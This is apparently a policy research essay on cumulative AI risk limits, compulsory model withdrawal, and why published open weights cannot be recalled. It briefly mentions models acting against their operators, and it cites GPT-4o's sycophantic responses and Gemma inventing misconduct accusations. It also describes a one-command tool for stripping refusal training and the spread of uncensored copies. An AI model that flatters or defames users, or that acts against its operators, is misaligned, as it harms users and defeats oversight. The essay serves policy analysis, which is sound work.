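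A regulator who weighs each month's risk separately could approve every month in good faith and still let the total risk become very large. At 1 percent a month, the probability of catastrophe reaches 70 percent in ten years. A cumulative limit prevents this only if it binds even when another month of deployment looks worthwhile. The limit also records how much risk the public agreed to. If a legislature accepted a 2 percent chance of catastrophe in return for the benefits of AI, its consent doesn't automatically extend to a second 2 percent.

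This reply doesn't show that the original limit was right. Lawmakers may have set it too low, or may since have learned that AI is more useful than they expected. In either case, they can vote for a larger allowance. The models would stay off unless they did, so officials could not raise the limit by doing nothing.

### Whether users would move to other models

Withdrawing a model reduces total risk only by the part of its hazard that doesn't reappear elsewhere. Let h be the model's monthly hazard, m the share that moves to other models, and w any new catastrophic risk that the withdrawal creates. The reduction in monthly hazard is

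h × (1 − m) − w

Model A's hazard is 0.0004. If withdrawing A moves three quarters of that hazard elsewhere and creates a new risk of 0.0001, total risk does not fall, and users lose access to A.

The June 2026 order may have come close to this for the specific danger that prompted it, because Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Users can also try to recreate a withdrawn model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were building their own versions before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. A homemade imitation may have weaker safeguards than the original, and regulators are less likely to know about it.

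This objection is strong against withdrawing one model, but it can mislead if regulators apply it to every model in turn. Suppose three companies run equally capable models that together add 0.0006 to the risk each month, all of it from people who would misuse whichever model was available. Withdrawing any one model would not reduce the risk, so each company can truthfully say that its model's marginal risk is zero, even though withdrawing all three would remove the whole 0.0006.

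A regulator that ranks withdrawals one at a time would give each of these three models a score of zero and leave them all running. So it also has to score groups of models that can replace each other, and withdraw a whole group if that removes enough risk.

This works only for models the regulator can reach, and a US order could not withdraw a Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7. The share of hazard that moves elsewhere, m, is therefore lower when several governments act together. It is also lower for dangers that depend on the most capable model. If only A can help with a particular attack, an attacker gains little by switching to C.

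### Models that help with defence

Some models also reduce risk, and withdrawing them removes that protection. The best-documented case is software security. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Within about a month they had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found in one version of Firefox, compared with 22 that an earlier Claude model had found in a previous version.

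More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to reverse the June order. They wrote in a letter that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). In the same article, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that a blunt restriction could slow repairs and push workarounds into less transparent channels.

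These sources have an interest in keeping the models available, and a vulnerability remains dangerous until someone repairs it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones. Many of the reports were recent, which partly explains the low number of patches, but Anthropic also says that maintainers are overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

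With a backlog like that, defenders would still have plenty to repair if they lost the model for a few weeks. A longer withdrawal would harm them more, especially once attackers had models of similar ability. Anthropic expects many companies to develop such models soon.

A cyberattack on power grids or hospitals could be large enough to count as a catastrophe, so the protection a model gives defenders belongs in the same calculation as the hazard it adds. Suppose that model A adds a hazard of 0.0004 a month, but defenders' use of it lowers the hazard from other sources by 0.0002. Withdrawing A from everyone then reduces the total by only 0.0002. If a small group of approved defenders keeps access, and this preserves all of the protection at a hazard of 0.00005, the total falls by 0.00035.

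In this example, limited access is better than complete withdrawal, but it would not be if most of A's hazard came from the model itself acting against its operators. Some models might prevent more catastrophic risk than they add. Withdrawing those would use up the allowance faster, so the argument for a duty to withdraw doesn't apply to them.

### Whether restriction or repair is enough

Once the allowance is exhausted, a filter that removes 90 percent of a model's hazard slows the overshoot but doesn't prevent it, because the remaining 10 percent still adds risk. So, taken literally, the premise that no measure milder than withdrawal keeps the risk within the limit follows from arithmetic.

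The objection to compulsory withdrawal is that it gives too much weight to a rough estimate. Assessors may not know whether the world has used 0.015 or 0.03 of cumulative hazard. It would be strange to switch off a useful model because it adds 0.00001 a month when the error in the estimate for any other model could be forty times as large. Repair also has an advantage over withdrawal, because users keep a safer version of a model they value and so have less reason to look for a replacement.

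A halting rule can allow for this by taking effect slightly early. If it halts development and withdraws the most dangerous models when 95 percent of the allowance has been used, 0.001 of cumulative hazard remains. Restricted models with a combined hazard of 0.00002 a month could run for 50 months before using up this reserve. A developer could keep its model deployed if it reduced the model's hazard enough to fit within the reserve.

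In the worked example, a filter that removes three quarters of A's hazard leaves 0.0001 a month, which alone would use up the reserve in ten months. So the filter would be good enough for a transition, or while assessors check their estimates, but not for keeping A deployed indefinitely.

Qualifying for the reserve would also require more evidence than there was in June, when Anthropic's new filter blocked one known technique. If assessors can't show that the remaining hazard is small, the case for withdrawal is stronger, even though the repair may have worked.

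### Deaths after nuclear shutdowns

Withdrawal can also cause harm unrelated to catastrophic risk. The best measurements of such harm come from nuclear power. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) examines the ten reactors that Germany closed between 2011 and 2017, after the Fukushima accident.

It is hard to work out what would have happened if the nuclear plants had stayed open, because demand, fuel prices and the supply of renewable power were also changing. The three economists trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much each German power plant would produce under given conditions. They then compared its predictions with and without the closures, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

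They put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. An early version of the study estimated 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. In the journal version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, so the earlier death toll may also be too high. They still concluded that the phase-out would look worthwhile only to policymakers who greatly exaggerated how likely or how costly a nuclear accident was.

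Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) found that electricity prices rose after Japan stopped nuclear generation following the Fukushima accident. The higher prices led people to use less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers put the toll of the accident itself at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. If their estimates hold for the whole country, higher prices probably caused more deaths than the accident within four years, an average of at least 340 a year.

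The figure depends on extending results from part of Japan to the rest, and the projected radiation toll would presumably have been higher without the evacuation. But the general finding is hard to dismiss. The evacuation and the shutdown, both precautions against radiation, each appear to have killed many more people than the radiation is expected to.

The comparison with AI holds in one important respect, because in both cases the harm depends on what replaces the thing withdrawn. Germany replaced nuclear power, which is low-carbon and rarely kills anyone, with a source of electricity that routinely kills people. If a hospital lost an AI model and went back to slower or less accurate diagnosis, patients could die, and voters and regulators might not notice. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, notes that 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey, and suggests that deaths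 from air pollution are harder to trace to a cause than deaths from an accident.

Withdrawing an AI model differs greatly from shutting down a nuclear plant. Almost everyone needs electricity, whereas many users of a withdrawn model could switch to an older one with little loss. Nobody has measured deaths from the withdrawal of an AI model. Most importantly, the harm from a nuclear accident is limited, and engineers can use decades of operating records to estimate its probability.

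Whether withdrawal is justified depends heavily on how many people the catastrophe would kill. Model A's hazard is 0.0048 a year. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, A causes 4,800 expected deaths a year, more than four times the German estimate. If assessors have overestimated the hazard fivefold, the figure is 960, and a withdrawal as harmful as Germany's would kill more people than it saved. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, A causes about 38 million expected deaths a year, far more than any plausible harm from withdrawal. But that conclusion depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure well.

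Coal deaths also don't count as nuclear accidents, so Germany's phase-out would look like a complete success under an allowance for nuclear catastrophe alone. An AI allowance likewise counts only catastrophic risk, so it would miss any other harm caused by withdrawing a model. The energy studies are therefore weak evidence that withdrawal fails to reduce catastrophic risk, but they are evidence against assuming that keeping within the limit is worthwhile whatever the other consequences.

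### What happened when GPT-4o was retired

The best-documented withdrawal of an established AI model was a commercial decision. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored the older model within days after users protested. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day.

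In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion. About 13 percent described depending on it for work, including one from a person who used it as a partner in a creative business. Many posters were angry that OpenAI had taken the choice away from them. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters felt, not how common those feelings were.

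Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that users often didn't accept a newer version as a replacement. It is unclear exactly what they had lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared 2,100 responses from GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios and found no statistically detectable difference in empathy. Users may have missed a familiar style, or the study's scoring may not have measured something they noticed. The study also didn't test GPT-5.2, which most users had moved to by then.

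Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for effects on mental health from 30 changes to AI companions, including the first removal of GPT-4o. They measured the language in related Reddit communities every day before and after each change, and used a statistical model to separate the change's effect from wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several of these rises were larger when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old model. Companies offered none in 22 of the 30 cases.

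This is evidence of distress in online communities, not of how many people became ill. Apart from changes that ended access completely, Do and colleagues included only those for which there was already evidence that users had reacted badly, which also makes the average look worse than it would for AI products in general.

Leaving a model in place can harm users too. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports that OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming responses contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The Decoder quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledging that some users loved the model and that it was harming others. The number of people hurt by its removal would have to be weighed against the number protected.

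The retirement of GPT-4o also shows that a withdrawal can upset users without removing much hazard. OpenAI initially left the model available through its API, so other companies could keep building products on it. A halting rule that ended access only in the best-known app would cause most of the distress while the model kept running elsewhere.

### Reliance on a lawful product

The remaining objection is a moral one, that withdrawal would be unfair to people who did nothing to use up the allowance. A small business may have built its work around a model that was legal, openly on sale, and safe as far as anyone could tell. Its owner would lose the model because of a limit that reckless developers may have exhausted.

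The harm that withdrawal would do to users is a good reason to soften it. Advance notice, a tested fallback and help with moving data would prevent much of the harm to businesses, and evidence from AI companions suggests that such help could also reduce distress. Where suddenly losing a model could kill people, as in emergency medicine, a regulator could set aside part of the risk allowance for a longer transition. People who bought a model before the halting rule existed have the strongest claim to this help.

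Customers' reliance on a model is a much weaker reason for keeping it forever than for keeping it temporarily, because most of the risk falls on people who are not the company's customers. Relying on a product doesn't give customers an unlimited right to endanger everyone else.

Exempting useful models also risks counting their benefits twice. Lawmakers who set an allowance of 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent presumably did so because they valued what AI would provide. If regulators then exempt a model because it is useful, they count its benefits again but not its risks. The exception is a benefit that lawmakers could not have known about, such as a new medical use. Such a benefit is a good argument for reconsidering the allowance, but lawmakers should have to accept that argument openly.

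None of this proves that the limit should always come first. Someone who thinks AI will soon prevent millions of deaths from disease could reasonably accept a much higher risk. We can learn from evidence how many people a withdrawal would harm and roughly how much risk it would remove, but weighing that harm against that risk, when they fall on different people, is a value judgment.

### How developers would respond

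A duty to withdraw deployed models would affect developers long before the allowance ran out. Without that duty, any model released before then could keep running afterwards, which would reward developers for rushing out as many models as possible while the allowance lasted. If developers had to withdraw those models when it ran out, a rushed release would earn less money and would bring the withdrawal date closer.

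Whether developers would take more care depends on who gets the benefit. Suppose three companies contribute equal hazards and one of them halves its own. Under a shared allowance, the combined hazard falls by a sixth, so all three can operate for 20 percent longer. If each company has a separate quota, the careful one can run its models for twice as long and its rivals gain nothing. Separate quotas therefore give a company a much stronger financial reason to make its models safer.

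Separate quotas also encourage honesty, because a company could report a rival's hidden incident without having to withdraw its own models any sooner. Under a shared allowance, it would have a reason to keep quiet, because the report would raise the estimate of the risk already used and bring forward the withdrawal of its own models.

A company that discovers an incident in its own model has a more difficult choice. Let V be the profit it would lose through withdrawal, p the chance that reporting the incident leads to withdrawal, q the chance that regulators discover it anyway, and F the fine for hiding it. If discovery always leads to withdrawal, a company that cares only about money will report the incident when

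p × V < q × (V + F)

Suppose that withdrawal would cost a company $1 billion and that reporting an incident has a 50 percent chance of causing it. Suppose also that a hidden incident has a 10 percent chance of coming to light, which would lead to both withdrawal and a fine. Reporting would then cost the company $500 million on average, while hiding the incident would cost $100 million plus a tenth of the fine. The fine would have to exceed $4 billion for reporting to be less expensive. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

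Nobody appears to have tested how AI developers' reporting changes when they face compulsory withdrawal, but there are reasons to expect it to get worse. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws a model faces legal, financial and reputational harm, and may fall behind less careful competitors. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure risk assessors to conclude that their models are safe. After the June order, a legal expert told Bloomberg Government that developers might cooperate less with government testing if they thought a wrong result could have such severe consequences.

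Increasing the chance of discovery would help more than increasing the fine. If outside assessors could read a company's incident logs directly and would find 60 percent of hidden incidents, the company in this example would be better off disclosing incidents even without a fine. Protecting employees who report incidents would also make discovery more likely.

Regulators could also be more lenient towards companies that report their own incidents. But if a report shows that a model is far more dangerous than anyone thought, letting the company keep running it as a reward for honesty would defeat the purpose of the rule. It would be better to withdraw the model and reward the company in another way, for example by waiving fines or paying part of its customers' transition costs.

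Developers could also try to make withdrawal politically impossible by getting more people to depend on their models. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English reactions to the first removal of GPT-4o, suggests that users' emotional attachment can lead providers to keep older models running longer than is technically sensible, despite known safety weaknesses. A company that expected regulators to spare popular models would have a reason to encourage that attachment.

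### Freeze, selective withdrawal or full withdrawal

Once an AI risk allowance is exhausted, a government could freeze development and leave every existing model in place, withdraw or restrict the models that contribute most to the remaining risk, or withdraw every model it can reach. The worked example illustrates how these options differ.

| Position | Measures in the worked example | Overshoot in the first year |
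|---|---|---|
| Freeze only | Stop development; A, B, C and D keep running | 42% of the allowance |
| Selective withdrawal | Also restrict A and withdraw C | 18% |
| Full withdrawal | Also withdraw A, B and C | 6%, all from open-weight model D |

A freeze is enough if almost all the danger comes from developing more capable models. With a reserve of 0.001, the models left running could together add about 0.00004 a month for two years without breaching the limit. In the worked example they add 17 times as much, so a freeze alone would fail. A freeze is also the right choice if withdrawal would only move users to equally dangerous models that no cooperating government could reach. The simplest pause suggested by the AI Futures Project is a freeze of this kind, but it is meant to gain time, not to enforce a cumulative limit.

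Selective withdrawal makes sense when models differ in their hazards and assessors can tell roughly which are worst. They don't need exact figures, and it is much easier to establish that A is more dangerous than C than to establish that A's hazard is 0.0004 a month. The AI Futures Project's support for un-deploying a misaligned model is a version of this position. The weakness of selective withdrawal is that companies can dispute every decision, and a regulator under pressure could exempt the most popular models instead of the safest ones.

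Full withdrawal is justified if the remaining hazard is so high that there is no time to choose which models to withdraw. Near the end of Gan's scenario, when the state hazard is about 0.60 a month, a freeze would leave a 45 percent chance of catastrophe within the first month. Full withdrawal would also be justified at a lower hazard if all the leading models shared a dangerous flaw, or if they were such close substitutes that removing only some would achieve nothing. In any of these cases, regulators would need to be able to reach most of the dangerous models and be confident that losing defensive tools and essential services would not create a larger risk.

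Selective withdrawal has the strongest case when models differ in hazard, as in the worked example. The rule should make withdrawal the default for any closed model whose hazard is too large for the reserve. To get an exception, the developer would have to show either that withdrawing the model and any close substitutes would not reduce total risk, or that a restricted version would fit within the reserve. Each exception should expire after a few months unless an independent body renews it, because more people will depend on a model the longer it stays in use, making it harder to withdraw.

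## Why released open weights cannot be recalled

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot obey an order to withdraw it, because other people have copies on their own machines. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not make anyone stop using the old one.

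### How weights spread

Most open weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can upload them again under another name, creating a mirror. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from the site between June 2020 and August 2025, counting each user at most once a day. Downloads are still a poor measure of use, because a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of customers, while automated software may download one every day and never run it.

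Many people want a smaller version that will run on their own computer. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits:

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) describes a method that uses 1.125 bits per weight and keeps about 90 percent of the model's ability. The model then needs 3.8 gigabytes, which fits easily on an ordinary laptop.

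Specialised groups do much of the work of compressing released models. Longpre and colleagues found that three of these groups, which mainly repackage other developers' models, accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. A compressed model is a different file from the original, so a website that searches only for exact copies will miss it.

Users also fine-tune models or merge the weights of several into one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the resulting family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and finds sprawling lines of descent. These trees are probably incomplete. *The ATOM Report* (2026), for example, identifies descendants by a label on each model's page that names its parent, so it would miss any model without that label.

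The most detailed figures on copying concern "uncensored" models, which people make by removing a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. That is an average of 2.4 copies per original, but the copies are distributed very unevenly. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models.

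Making these models has become much easier. Until late 2025 it took some knowledge of a model's internal workings, but a tool called Heretic then reduced the job to a single command. Producers had been publishing about 89 new uncensored models a month, and the rate rose to about 338. (The counts are approximate, because 10a Labs used a language model to classify the pages and had no human check its results. They also exclude other websites and private copies.)

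Other companies can run the released weights on their servers and sell access, so customers don't need suitable hardware. Nobody can monitor all of this use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests indirect methods, such as watching publicly hosted models derived from the weights and studying how people misuse similar closed models. Developers can also build identifying marks into the weights or their outputs. These marks might help an investigator trace a copy but wouldn't disable it, and they are harder to preserve when users can alter the model.

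### Attempts to withdraw published weights

Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers on 24 February 2023 under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights, as VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down.

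Meta's representatives sent takedown requests, including one on 20 March asking GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove a project that helped people download LLaMA. GitHub disabled that project and its copies, 403 in all (GitHub, 2023). Meanwhile, programmers had started adapting the model to ordinary hardware. According to Mondaq, they got a version with 13 billion weights to run on a laptop, and a variant made at Stanford could run on a phone. In June, two US senators described LLaMA as available to "anyone, anywhere in the world" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

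Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers published in April 2024. They deleted it within hours because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and then uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Commercial hosts had copies too. OctoAI had just launched the largest version for its customers, and it kept that version available after Microsoft withdrew the model. DeepInfra offers a smaller version (*WizardLM-2-7B*, 2024).

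The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, shows how much demand can move to a copy. Stanford researchers had found links to child sexual abuse images in the model's training data, and offenders were using the model to make more such images. Runway removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of old research models, so the company may not have been trying to stop people from using it.

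People downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than six million times in the month before its removal from Hugging Face, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). It was still available on Civitai, another model-sharing site, along with hundreds of derived models. An identical copy was back on Hugging Face by 7 September. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 3.77 million monthly downloads for that copy at one point and 2.36 million later.

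Longpre and colleagues rank the re-uploaded model second in downloads among models that appeared on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025. Another archived copy ranks fifth. Automated software probably accounts for some of these downloads, but that also means many programs had switched to the new address.

Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that imitates human speech, on 25 August 2025 and announced on 5 September that people had misused it. In an earlier version of its notice, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had disabled the project until "out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could not meet that condition because other people already had the model. According to its log, the volunteer project vibevoice-community (2025) backed up the code on 4 September. According to *vibevoice-models*, a user uploaded a copy of the largest version's weights the same day.

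Microsoft only partly withdrew VibeVoice. According to its *VibeVoice* (2025) page, the company removed the code for generating speech and disabled its online demonstration, but the page still links to the weights of a smaller version.

Microsoft's *Mage* page dates the release of Mage-Flow, a small image generator, to 22 July 2026. Microsoft later took the weights off Hugging Face for unclear reasons, but a user's copy, M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow*, offers the exact files downloaded around 30 July, and Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* offers repackaged and compressed versions.

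Google's withdrawal of Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, was narrower still. Gemma had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against Senator Marsha Blackburn. Google removed it on 31 October 2025, hours after she published a letter of complaint (Whitwam, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, 2025). Developers could still reach it through Google's programming interface (Android Authority, *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*, 2025). Gemma is an open-weight model, so the change did not affect anyone who had already downloaded it.

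These cases probably make copying look more certain than it is, since a model that vanished because nobody saved it would attract little attention. None of them involved a government that threatened to punish people for keeping a copy. But a halting rule would mainly concern the most capable open models, which people are most eager to save.

### Withdrawal from supply and recall

When a developer deletes a model's original page, one supplier stops distributing new copies. Under the EU's definitions, this is a withdrawal but not a recall, because existing copies still work. California's SB 1047 allowed for this by limiting its shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

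Recalling weights is also harder than recalling cars because anyone who has a copy can make more. A manufacturer that fixes 99 percent of its defective cars removes about 99 percent of the danger from the defect. But if a developer could somehow delete 99.9 percent of three million copies of a model, 3,000 would remain, and anyone who had one could put it back online.

### Legal tools against copies

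| Tool | Whom it can stop | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the licence | Companies that respect licences | Anonymous users, and anyone whose licence the developer cannot end |
| Copyright notice | Websites that host unauthorised copies | People with private copies or torrents, and users with permission to share |
| Order to hosting sites | Websites within the government's reach | Foreign sites and private copies |
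| Ban on importing or using a model | Domestic companies | Users abroad, and people at home who ignore the ban |
| App-store ban | People who install apps only from official stores | People who download the weights directly |

Some developers reserve the right to end a user's licence. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), for example, allows Meta to end the agreement if a user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model. But a user doesn't breach a licence when other people's activities exhaust a risk allowance. Future licences could make exhaustion a ground for termination. This would give large companies a strong reason to stop using the model, but it would do little to stop someone who had downloaded it anonymously.

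VibeVoice and Mage-Flow were both released under the MIT licence, which lets people copy and share the models and has no clause for ending that permission. The volunteers who re-uploaded them relied on it. Even a strict licence can get lost as people derive new models from old ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* finds that licences tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards more permissive ones in this process. Someone using a model several steps removed from the original might therefore never see the original conditions.

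Copyright notices can get material removed quickly from large websites, as Meta's did on GitHub, but they depend on the owner's cooperation, so a regulator cannot use them if the developer wants its model to stay available. An owner that has already given everyone permission to share a model will also struggle to claim that the copies are unauthorised. If the person who posted the material objects to a notice, GitHub restores it after about two weeks unless the owner goes to court.

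Even the ownership of weights can be unclear. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* thread records that Stability AI, which had paid for the computing behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, asked the site to remove the model after Runway published it. Stability AI called it a leak of its intellectual property, but later dropped the request. Courts also have not settled whether weights, which a computer produces, are protected by copyright at all.

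A government could order websites to remove a model without the owner's help. It could also focus on a few accounts, because three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. But removing an account doesn't remove the copies other people have made from it. Triangle104, the second largest of the three, disappeared from Hugging Face in 2026 along with its models, and 10a Labs reports that downstream copies of its 936 compressed models persist.

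An order would also have to cover both downloads and use on the website. Civitai once removed several Stability AI models and 563 derivatives from its online image generator but still let people download the derivatives. A rule that only required ending "access" through the site might allow such downloads.

Customs officers cannot stop weights at a border, so an import ban would in practice be a ban on downloading or using them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released a powerful open-weight model, Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE (2026) described reports that the US government might ban American companies from using Chinese models of this kind. Such a ban would probably work well for banks and software companies, which have lawyers, auditors and customers who ask what they use. It would not reduce use in other countries.

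### What partial removal achieves

If the major websites remove a model, fewer people will use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere. After the Stanford findings, the researcher David Thiel called on legitimate platforms to stop offering the old version of Stable Diffusion so that it would disappear from what Fortune (2023) called "all but the darkest corners of the internet".

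If only the original page disappears, the weights are still very easy to get. A user of Hugging Face's forum, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for help when Runway's page no longer worked. Someone replied with the address of an identical copy on the same site.

Data from 10a Labs provide some evidence that convenience affects how much people use uncensored models. It identified 1,643 publicly shared applications that used or recommended these models, and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. Programmers were creating about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and at least 140 a month by late 2025. The increase began before Heretic led to a surge of new models on Hugging Face, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with a single command. If easier installation caused the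 increase, removing a model from the easiest services would reduce its use considerably, even if many copies remained elsewhere.

Removing a model from official pages also ends the developer's own hosting and updates. Without updates, the model gradually becomes less attractive as newer software stops supporting it and competitors improve. But people who keep it also miss any safety fixes. This loss is smaller than it would be with a closed model, because the developer of an open model could never make users install updates.

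Large companies are the likeliest to stop using a withdrawn model, because they have the most to lose from a lawsuit or a fine. They may also do much of the harmless work, so a fall in total use could greatly exceed the fall in risk. Suppose casual users account for a fifth of open-weight model D's hazard in the worked example, and determined attackers account for the rest. If removal stops 90 percent of the casual users and 10 percent of the attackers, D's hazard falls by 26 percent:

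0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

If casual users account for four fifths of the hazard, removal would reduce it by 74 percent. A smaller reduction seems more realistic for catastrophic misuse, because someone planning a serious attack will probably spend an afternoon looking for a copy. Removal would do more to prevent accidents, which can happen to anyone who runs the model.

### Hidden copies and very large models

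A copy that nobody can find is a problem only if someone can run it, and smaller models are easier to run because they need less memory. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so someone with a copy can run it on a laptop without an internet connection, and no cloud company or regulator would know. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41 percent of the uncensored models and copies in the 10a Labs data.

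A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the weights alone would need seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Someone could run the model on cheaper equipment by constantly loading parts of it from a disk, but it would be extremely slow. People can easily hide the file, but most would have to rent hardware to use the model well, and a hosting company can refuse them.

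This may be why most people still download small models. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few users with powerful machines account for most of the increase in the average.

For now, the open models that are hardest to suppress are usually not the most capable ones, but this protection is temporary. At 1.125 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model would shrink from 500 gigabytes to about 141, which would fit on two of those chips. Compression that severe might damage the model too much to be useful, but methods are improving, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from smaller models. A hidden copy that its owner cannot use today may therefore become usable later.

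### Stolen weights

Weights can escape even if their developer never meant to publish them, as LLaMA's did.

The law is clearer when weights are stolen than when they are published, because the developer never gave the public permission to copy them. Police could also treat the theft as a crime. But the developer may not know about it. An intelligence service or criminal gang that stole a frontier model would have good reason to hide the theft, so there might be only a few copies and no public page to remove.

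A theft would also make a later withdrawal less effective. In the worked example, withdrawing closed models A, B and C leaves only D running, which adds risk equal to 6 percent of the original allowance in the first year. If thieves already had A and its hazard stayed the same, the total would be 30 percent. A's actual hazard could be lower if the thieves had little hardware, or higher if they removed its safeguards.

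## What a halting rule can achieve when open weights exist

Nobody can recall published weights, so no halting rule can reduce the total hazard below the hazard they pose. In the worked example, a government that stops development and withdraws closed models A, B and C cuts the monthly hazard from 0.0012 to 0.0001. The remaining hazard comes from open-weight model D and amounts to 6 percent of the allowance each year, which would use up a second allowance in just under 17 years.

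Withdrawing the closed models is still worthwhile, since they account for six sevenths of the hazard that remains after development halts. But the rule would achieve less if D were more hazardous. If D's hazard were 0.0006 a month, as much as the three closed models combined, withdrawing all three would only halve the remaining hazard, and D alone would exceed the allowance by 36 percent in the first year.

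Safety research also reduces risk less for open models than for closed ones. In Gan's formula, new safety knowledge reduces every model's hazard by the same proportion. That is reasonable for a closed model, because its developer can add filters and monitoring. But existing copies of an open model remain unchanged, so the knowledge helps mainly if it lets potential victims protect themselves.

### Charging for an open release in advance

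A regulator can allow for the floor by counting an open release's future risk against the allowance on the day of publication. A reservation for a closed model covers only the months its developer plans to run it, but an open model has no end date, so its reservation has to cover all the hazard it will ever add.

If D's hazard stays at 0.0001 a month, ten years of it costs 0.012. Without a time limit the sum grows forever, and no allowance could cover it. If the hazard instead halves every two years, the total over all future time is finite:

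0.0001 × 24 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.0035

About 97 percent of that risk falls in the first ten years, so the choice of time limit hardly matters. A hazard that rises before it falls adds much more total risk.

| How D's hazard changes after release | Charge | Share of the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant, counted for ten years | 0.0120 | 60% |
| Halves every two years | 0.0035 | 17% |
| Doubles over two years, then halves every two years | 0.0104 | 52% |

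The charge makes the allowance run out sooner. The other sources in the example add 0.0011 a month. If D's developer published it shortly before the allowance ran out, a charge of 0.0035 would bring the halt forward by about three months, and a charge of 0.012 by about eleven. The government would stop development and withdraw A, B and C on that earlier date, leaving room within the limit for D's later hazard. Without that room, the total would pass the limit whatever the government did.

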